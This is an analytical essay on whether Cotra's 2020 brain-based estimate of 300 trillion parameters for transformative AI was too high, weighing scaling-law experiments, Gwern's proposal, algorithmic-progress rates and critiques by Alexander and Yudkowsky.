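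Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation widely known, has drawn a different lesson from similar numbers. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported Hinton's view that GPT-4, with at most a trillion connections, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. In October, Fortune reported, Hinton told 60 Minutes that the biggest chatbots had about 1 trillion connections and people about 100 trillion. According to an extract on the website Digital Scholarship, Hinton said that a chatbot still "knows far more than you do in your hundred trillion connections", which suggested to Hinton that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

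If Hinton is right, an AI model needs fewer connections than a brain to hold the same knowledge, which counts against brain-scale estimates. But a chatbot has read tens of thousands of times as much text as a person, so it would probably know more facts even if its learning method were worse. Backpropagation may be better at fitting a lot of data into few connections, while the brain may be better at learning a lot from little data. Hinton's comparison is evidence for the first ability, but it doesn't show whether a model could match the brain at the second without as many connections.

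### Gwern's proposal

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen proposes that the brain's size lets people generalise so well. Branwen suggests that today's models settle too early into relying on memorised facts and shortcuts, and that a much larger network, trained differently on much less text, would remember less of it but learn the underlying rules.

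The proposal builds on an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network memorised the answers to a set of arithmetic problems but got nearly every new problem wrong. After much more training, it began to get the new ones right because it had found a general method. Gwern suggests that a high learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters large, could push a network out of the memorised solution sooner. Training would alternate between high rates, to escape a poor solution, and low ones, to refine a better one. The network would have to be very large for there to be smooth paths from one solution to another.

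Gwern has in mind a dense network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on about 100 million words of varied text. The upper figure is close to the brain's synapse count, but Gwern reaches it by a loose analogy with other networks. Networks in grokking experiments, and in estimates of the model size needed to resist deliberately misleading inputs, tend to be several orders of magnitude larger than seems reasonable for the task. If GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, a similar excess would give roughly 100 trillion.

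The idea is untested, and Gwern rates it "unlikely" to be right. The blogger Goedecke finds a further leap in generalisation plausible, since people generalise better than neural networks do and it would be odd if the networks had already reached their limit. That is a reason to expect better learning methods, but not to expect that they will need 100 trillion parameters.

Some of Gwern's own evidence weakens the case for size. Ravens and parrots behave almost as intelligently as chimpanzees despite their small brains, which makes it harder to treat the number of connections as the main cause of intelligence. Children who lose half of their brain early in life can often still develop well, but half of 1e14 synapses is still 5e13, so these children don't show that a far smaller network would be enough.

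Testing the proposal would take less computation than the model's size suggests. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one pass through 130 million tokens with 1e14 parameters takes about 8e22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. Sixteen passes would take about 1.2e24 FLOP, less than half of Kimi K2's. Memory would be a bigger obstacle. The parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times more. Gwern expects most of the cost to come from trial and error.

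### What the scaling laws imply

The 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models, which reach a given loss after fewer tokens. Under the Chinchilla laws of 2022, parameters and data should instead increase in roughly equal proportion. Both were about saving computation, at a time when developers had plenty of fresh text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the Chinchilla formula, which has the same form as the loss formula behind the densing law, plus a constant, E:

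L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict the next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters (N) and too few training tokens (D).

The formula limits how much data extra parameters can save. In the 2022 fit, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. When a developer divides computation between size and data to minimize loss, the size term is 0.82 times the data term (0.28 ÷ 0.34). An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss. The data could therefore shrink by a factor of about 8.5 (1.82^(1/0.28)).

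Dwarkesh rounds this to ten and compares it with a human advantage of somewhere between thousands and millions. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, so enlarging today's models can't close the gap.

This argument's weakness is that the formula describes training in which a model sees each piece of text once, so it can't set a limit for methods designed to learn as much as possible from a small amount of text. Researchers have since tested such methods directly.

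### Experiments with scarce data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times. With the usual training methods, increasing model size soon stopped improving results, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a method that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that the network keeps large values only where the data repeatedly call for them. At the learning rate Kim and colleagues chose for their largest model, the usual setting would shrink each parameter by 0.01 percent per step. The best setting shrank it by 0.32 percent. With weight decay tuned in this way, the loss fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters:

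loss = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02, with N in billions

Size did therefore help a model to learn from scarce data, but the formula predicts little further gain from brain-scale size. It predicts a loss of about 3.47 for 1.4 billion parameters and 3.43 for 1e14. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the usual method would with 2.09 times as much text, and an infinitely large model would raise that only to 2.29 times. Four small models are weak evidence of how one 70,000 times larger would behave, but the trend shows no sign of the thousandfold savings in data that the argument for brain-scale size depends on.

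Weight decay also accounted for much of the improvement. The best model trained in the usual way had a loss of 3.75. A 300-million-parameter model with well-tuned weight decay reached 3.57, more than half the way to 3.43.

Kim and colleagues did better with ensembles, groups of models that train separately on the same text and average their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the limit the researchers had predicted for a single model of any size, so the arrangement of the parameters evidently mattered more than their number.

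Q Labs has since taken this approach further with *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens, about as many words as a child hears by the age of 13. In March 2026 Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens.

| Method | Tokens | Parameters | Parameters per token | Data saving |
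|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 7 | 2.1 times |
| One model, extrapolated (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.3 times |
| Five models (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 7 billion | 35 | 3.75 times |
| Ensemble, extrapolated (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.2 times |
| Ensemble (Q Labs) | 100 million | 18 billion | 180 | 10 times |

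The two groups measured their savings against different ordinary models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Q Labs also changed more than size: its models ran some of their layers several times, which adds computation but not parameters. In April, the record holder in the contest's one-hour category had 1.4 billion parameters, about half as many as the model Q Labs started with.

Lovelace and colleagues provide better evidence for size, because they held both data and computation fixed. They trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters, fitted a new scaling law, and tested its advice. With 500 million tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law recommended a model of 700 million parameters that reads the text ten times. The new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three readings. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.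 (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

This contradicts *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey that recommends repeating the data more times before adding parameters when data is short. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how an influential 2023 study analysed its results. They also found that larger models overfit faster on repeated text, so their advantage depends on limiting the number of repetitions or using strong weight decay, which cut the damage from overfitting by about 70 percent.

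Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether size and data contribute separately to the loss, as the Chinchilla formula assumes. They trained models with between 72 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens. Increasing model size helped less when there was less training text, so the formula may overstate the benefit of size in the low-data conditions that matter for the comparison with people.

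One of Xu and colleagues' results is more favourable to Gwern's idea. They hid random words in the text during part of the training, which made it harder for a model to rely on memorised passages. This lowered the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and by about 0.03 for the two largest. Large models may therefore gain more from better training methods, although the overall effect was equivalent to training on only 1.3 times as much data.

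### From small experiments to 1e14 parameters

These experiments support the claim that a larger network can learn more from the same text if its training prevents overfitting. They don't show that human-like learning needs 1e14 parameters. The measured data savings are about 2 to 10 times, but Kimi K2 was trained on 34,000 times as many tokens as a college-aged person has read, so even a tenfold saving would leave a factor of 3,400.

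But nobody has tested a model with anything like the brain's ratio of size to experience. The Q Labs ensemble had 180 parameters per token, and a brain has about 220,000 synapses per token of language. A new effect might appear between those ratios, as Gwern expects. The existing results give no particular reason to predict one, but they can't rule one out.

Loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gwern points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicts the next token better than people do, yet people are far better at most other things. If extra connections mainly help with rare and difficult problems, average loss on ordinary web text would hardly show it. Kim and colleagues found that models with a lower loss also scored better on three tests, but the questions were easy ones about science and common sense.

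Other explanations of how people learn from little data don't require a large network. Evolution may have given people a better learning method, or a brain that starts out prepared for the world it will meet. The choice of data matters too. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, including a few extra examples of particular grammatical patterns. On one narrow test of how words like "himself" refer back to a noun, it scored 78.9 percent, while the much larger Llama 3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6 percent.

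Even if learning from scarce data requires a large network, the finished model may not need to be large. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight models totaling 2.4 billion parameters, then used text the ensemble generated to help train a single 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. A 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text from another model of the same size also improved, and matched the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Gwern also expects that developers could shrink a very large network once it had learned the right general methods.

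### What a model would have to learn from scarce data

Models can do many jobs without learning efficiently. Dwarkesh notes that developers can train a model once, on far more practice than a human lifetime allows, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, a model can also generate its own practice by attempting the same problem hundreds or thousands of times. Brain-scale size would add little in these areas, even if it made learning more efficient.

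Learning from less data could matter most for work that offers few examples and no easy way to make more. A scientist in a new field may have only a handful of experiments to learn from. Someone who runs a company or a ten-year research programme sees very few of them from beginning to end. A new employee has to learn the habits of one office. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that assumption applies most strongly in cases like these.

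Current models can learn some things from a few examples, as long as the examples fit in the text they are reading. Gwern cites an experiment in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book. The broad knowledge a model gains in training seems to make such learning possible, much as an adult's earlier experience does, and this learning doesn't require anywhere near 1e14 parameters. Dwarkesh replies that teaching a trained model a lasting new professional skill still takes examples from hundreds of experts, while an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language.

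Kim and colleagues tested a case closer to this by giving more mathematical text to a 3-billion-parameter model that already had broad training. With 4 billion tokens and standard settings, the model averaged 30.6 percent on three mathematics tests. Repeating the data and using smaller training batches raised the average to 35.8 percent without adding parameters. An ensemble of eight such models, with 24 billion parameters in total, reached 40.6 percent. That was slightly better than a single model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens, more than 17 times as much data. The extra parameters and the better training each contributed about half of the gain.

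An intelligence explosion may also be able to start before AI learns efficiently. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI could become extremely good at AI research inside a data centre and then invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. The model that started the explosion could then be small and inefficient, whatever the size of its successor. This depends on whether AI can do AI research without learning from scarce data. Models can practise writing and testing code almost without limit, but the largest training runs are expensive and few. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, their methods fell well short of the human one.

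If a transformative model has to keep learning from rare experience while it works, shrinking it after training becomes less attractive. A smaller copy could keep the large network's skills but might lose the spare capacity that let the network learn them from so little data. The case for brain-scale size is therefore stronger for a model that keeps learning throughout its working life than for one that learns nearly everything before release.

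## What the gap means for the 2020 forecast

As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the 2020 forecast, Cotra first estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. A separate part of the forecast then lowered that requirement each year to account for improving methods. Cotra's figure of 300 trillion parameters was therefore not a claim about the AI of 2026, and a fair comparison with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion has to allow for the same improvement.

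### The estimate adjusted for progress

Cotra's formula for training compute, F × H × K × P^α, gives a rough way to convert a reduction in compute into a reduction in model size. Cotra kept a fixed ratio between F, the computation a model performs per subjective second, and P, its number of parameters. With α at 0.8, training compute therefore rises as P^1.8. If better methods cut the necessary compute by some factor and the ratio of F to P stays the same, the necessary number of parameters falls by that factor raised to the power 1/1.8.

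Algorithmic progress of 30 percent a year, roughly the rate Cotra assumed, divides the training compute required by 1.3^6, or 4.8, over six years. The parameter count then falls by a factor of 4.8^(1/1.8), or 2.4, to 125 trillion. The table repeats the calculation for faster rates. These figures are only illustrative, because Cotra applied algorithmic progress to training compute and did not adjust the parameter count.

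| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fall in compute over six years | Fall in size | Adjusted size | Adjusted size ÷ Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times | 125 trillion | 45 |
| 1.7 times | 23 times | 5.7 times | 53 trillion | 19 |
| 3 times | 729 times | 39 times | 7.7 trillion | 2.8 |
| 6 times | 47,000 times | 390 times | 0.76 trillion | 0.3 |

The rate of 1.7 comes from a study of image recognition. Cotra used that rate as a starting point and then lowered it. Epoch AI generally uses the threefold rate. Its *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year through better training techniques and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind that rate, notes that progress differs widely between areas of computing and some areas stagnate.

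The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who placed models and tests on a single scale. They assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. WinoGrande is the reference test, with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of 83 percent on WinoGrande. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it predicts 93 percent.

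Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The scale lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, and so estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one's capability. It also reduces every kind of ability to one number, although some models are clearly better at programming and others at images.

With threefold progress, the adjusted size is 7.7 trillion parameters, which removes most of the apparent hundredfold gap and falls between the two largest models Musk said his company was training, at 6 and 10 trillion. With sixfold progress, Kimi K3 is more than three times as large as the forecast would now require.

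The adjusted estimate matches Kimi K3 exactly if algorithms improve about fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly improvement at two to six times, so the evidence on algorithmic progress doesn't settle whether Kimi K3 is larger or smaller than the estimate. The choice of α matters much less. If data had to grow in full proportion to size (α = 1), the threefold rate would give 11 trillion parameters and the sixfold rate 1.4 trillion.

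A reversed gap would be a problem for the view that the 2020 estimate was far too high. Models with more than 0.76 trillion parameters are now common, and none has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their effects may lag behind their abilities. But if the sixfold rate is right and these models are not transformative, the original estimate of 300 trillion may have been too low for the methods of 2020.

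### Why the adjustment is partly arbitrary

The calculation assumes that better methods shrink a model and its training data together. At the threefold rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 729 in six years. In the table, that reduction comes from a model about 39 times smaller, trained on about 19 times less data. The same saving in compute would leave the model at 300 trillion parameters if it came entirely from using less data, or at 0.4 trillion if it came entirely from shrinking the model.

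Developers have saved compute by following the Chinchilla scaling laws, which call for smaller models trained on more text. They have also saved compute with mixtures of experts, which make models larger, so no single conversion from compute to size covers both methods.

Mixture-of-experts models also compare differently on computation than on parameters. At the sixfold rate, F falls from 1e16 to about 2.6e13 FLOP per subjective second. Kimi K3 performs about 6e11, which is still about 40 times too low, even though the model has more parameters than the adjusted estimate. At the threefold rate, its computation is about 400 times too low.

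Comparing training compute directly avoids having to divide progress between model size and data. The next table shows Cotra's medians for the three horizons, lowered to account for six years of progress.

| Horizon | Cotra's median, 2020 methods | After threefold yearly progress | After sixfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1e31 FLOP | 1.4e28 | 2e26 |
| Medium | 3e34 FLOP | 4e31 | 6e29 |
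| Long | 1e38 FLOP | 1.4e35 | 2e33 |

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. The short-horizon estimate with sixfold progress is about twice that. Every other combination implies that today's training runs are at least a hundred times too small for a transformative model. These figures don't contradict the forecast, since nobody has clearly built such a model, but they would if a model trained with about 1e26 FLOP turned out to be transformative.

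Even a rate of algorithmic progress measured in compute may not carry over from today's models to brain-scale ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain comes from innovations that help more as training runs grow, and that the rate depends strongly on which older method is the baseline. A method that saves little compute in a small run might save a great deal in a run of 1e31 FLOP. Nobody has done a run that large, so the saving at that scale is unknown.

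### Why the forecast came out late

The 2020 forecast gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary. By February 2026, most forecasters gave dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten that month, Alexander asked how a forecast with so many sound assumptions had ended up about twenty years late.

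In a 2025 report card, John Crox checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against data from Epoch AI. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on spending and the price of computation. They had expected effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Algorithmic progress, which was 200 percent a year instead of the expected 30, accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

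Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source on it was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, newer networks could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because a transformative task has no neat benchmark for researchers to optimise. Later research pointed to faster progress instead. Alexander reports that progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

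Cotra also assumed that, for the short horizon, better methods could reduce the training compute required by at most about two orders of magnitude by 2100. At threefold progress a year, AI developers would have reached that limit in a little over four years.

Alexander also concludes that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a model that keeps only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates. This is a fair defence against people who mocked the anchor based on evolution, but it doesn't show that brain size was a good starting point, because the remaining anchor assumes 300 trillion parameters.

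An error in the size estimate could have shifted the forecast by several years, though the error about growth matters more, as Alexander says. He puts the gap between 2020 models and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 22 years if compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and 12 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7, so the error about growth makes a difference of ten years. If the true requirement was a hundred times fewer parameters, the estimate of training compute was too high by a factor of 4,000. That adds another six and a half years to the error at the slower rate, or three and a half at the faster one.

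The compute requirement matters even more in Crox's own results. Davidson's model originally put the full automation of the economy around 2040. Updating only the growth rates brought this forward to late 2034. Cutting the effective compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP had a larger effect, bringing the date forward to 2032 on its own. The two changes together brought it forward to late 2028 in the central scenario. The lower requirement is based on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's estimate of how much more compute the remaining tasks would take. This makes it a shaky figure, but one that doesn't depend on estimates of the brain.

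Some critics identified the forecast's treatment of algorithmic progress as a weak point well before Alexander's retrospective. Nostalgebraist warned that the results depended on how far readers trusted that part of the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than the forecast assumed. He also objected that Cotra gave the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. The forecast's wide spread of dates therefore left out much of the uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter most.

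### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined conversation with forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that forecasters find comparisons of computation more convincing only because they understand that difference less well.

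On this view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. They can learn from the brain only how much computing power a mind produced by evolution needs, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's.

Yudkowsky also thought that an estimate based on the most efficient method anyone can imagine today should be too high more often than too low. Knowledge of how to build AI accumulates and is rarely lost, so the most efficient known method tends to improve. Yudkowsky wrote that developers would find a different route rather than train "entire brain-sized 300,000,000,000,000-parameter models" with somewhat better algorithms.

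Cotra's forecast allows for algorithmic progress, which seems to address this, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate could capture such progress. If methods had improved about 50-fold since 2006, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times as much computation. Yudkowsky found that absurd, because some older methods would not have worked at any affordable scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports this part of the objection, since it found that measured progress depends on scale and on the reference method.

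The record since 2021 gives mixed support to the rest of Yudkowsky's criticism. He offered mixtures of experts as an example of a method that needs less compute, though he doubted they would succeed. Nearly every large open model now uses one, but this has raised parameter counts, not lowered them. Alexander sees no fundamental change of method since 2020. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism addressed assumptions the forecast did not make about how developers would build transformative AI. A forecaster can use the compute needed for one known method without predicting that anyone will use that method.

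A critic on the forum LessWrong sided with Yudkowsky in a reply to Alexander's retrospective. The critic compared the forecast to a rough estimate made by multiplying several guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of a little under five. The errors cancel this way only when each guess has some connection to the truth. One guess with no such connection can spoil the answer, and averaging it with other unconnected guesses doesn't help. The critic thought Cotra's estimate of the compute a transformative model requires was a guess of this kind, and badly wrong.

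The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that AI had stayed on its earlier trend. Reasoning models improved by doing more computation after training, which Cotra's model did not track. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took less than about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so reasoning had given AI a few years' progress cheaply without changing the longer trend. Either way, a forecast based on a model's size and training will miss part of what a reasoning model can do.

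### Cotra's revisions

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. Most of her reasons differed from the one Alexander gave in 2026.

Cotra's most important change was to lower the bar for what AI would have to do. In 2020 she pictured a model that could replace people across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research might be enough, since AI could then speed up its own development. One field should be easier to automate than much of the economy, and Cotra said this reduced her estimates of both model size and horizon length. She also decided that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated.

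However, she still used the brain as a reference point. She gave new weight to the possibility that developers could reach transformative AI by scaling language models to roughly brain size, with a horizon of about a second.

In the discussion under Cotra's post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, some readers took the Chinchilla laws, which were then new, as a reason to expect AI sooner. Cotra took them as a reason to expect it later, because her method fixed the model's size from the brain and then estimated how much data a model of that size needed, and the new laws implied it needed more. One reader asked why anyone should hold the size fixed when researchers had just found a way to train with less compute.

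Another reader proposed that the brain is large because data is hard for an animal to get. An animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have built a larger brain than it would have if experience were plentiful. Developers can get more text far more easily, so the reader concluded that models much smaller than a brain might match human performance if they had enough data. This is the converse of the argument about scarce data, and it would lead us to expect the success of models like Kimi K3 on expert work.

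Cotra's more recent forecasts have even earlier dates. In the 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI by 2031 or 2032 was about 10 percent. Cotra has since put the chance of a weaker milestone by then at roughly 50 percent.

### What people mean by "too high"

Critics who call the estimate too high may mean that a transformative model would have needed fewer than 300 trillion parameters even with the methods of 2020. The LessWrong critic comes closest to saying this, but about compute rather than parameters. There is very little evidence on this claim, because testing it would mean training enormous models with outdated methods, which no developer has a reason to do. PaLM, a dense model from 2022, suggests that 540 billion parameters were not enough with methods close to those of 2020, but that leaves open a range of nearly three orders of magnitude between PaLM's size and the estimate.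 Schneider-Joseph's objection to Cotra's analogies weakens the case for the estimate without showing whether it was too high or too low. Alexander thinks the requirements have held up well, given how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go.

The view that 300 trillion parameters is too high for the methods of 2026 is easier to defend. Yudkowsky's argument predicted this, Cotra moved towards it in her 2022 revision, and even Alexander's account implies it if some of the measured progress has gone into making models smaller. The main evidence is that models with 1 to 3 trillion parameters do expert work. People who think a model must be brain-scale to learn from scarce data can still disagree, because the tests on which these models do well seldom measure that kind of learning.

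Yudkowsky and the LessWrong critic go further, claiming that the size of a brain was never informative. But an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred can still be informative if it is closer than people would otherwise have guessed. Kimi K3 falls within Cotra's range, which included models up to about a thousand times smaller or larger than the central figure, but so would almost any model that a developer could have built in the 2020s. The early arrival of capable AI doesn't settle whether brain size was informative either. Yudkowsky expected it partly because people might discover a new approach, while Alexander thinks the old approach succeeded sooner.

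A better test is whether models can do what similarly sized brains of smaller animals can. Kimi K3 has about three times as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, and performs somewhat less computation per subjective second than Cotra's estimate for a mouse. But the abilities of the model and the mouse are too different to rank. Cotra conceded in 2022 that her framework was of little help in such cases, since nobody knew how well a mouse could program if breeders had selected mice for programming over thousands of years.
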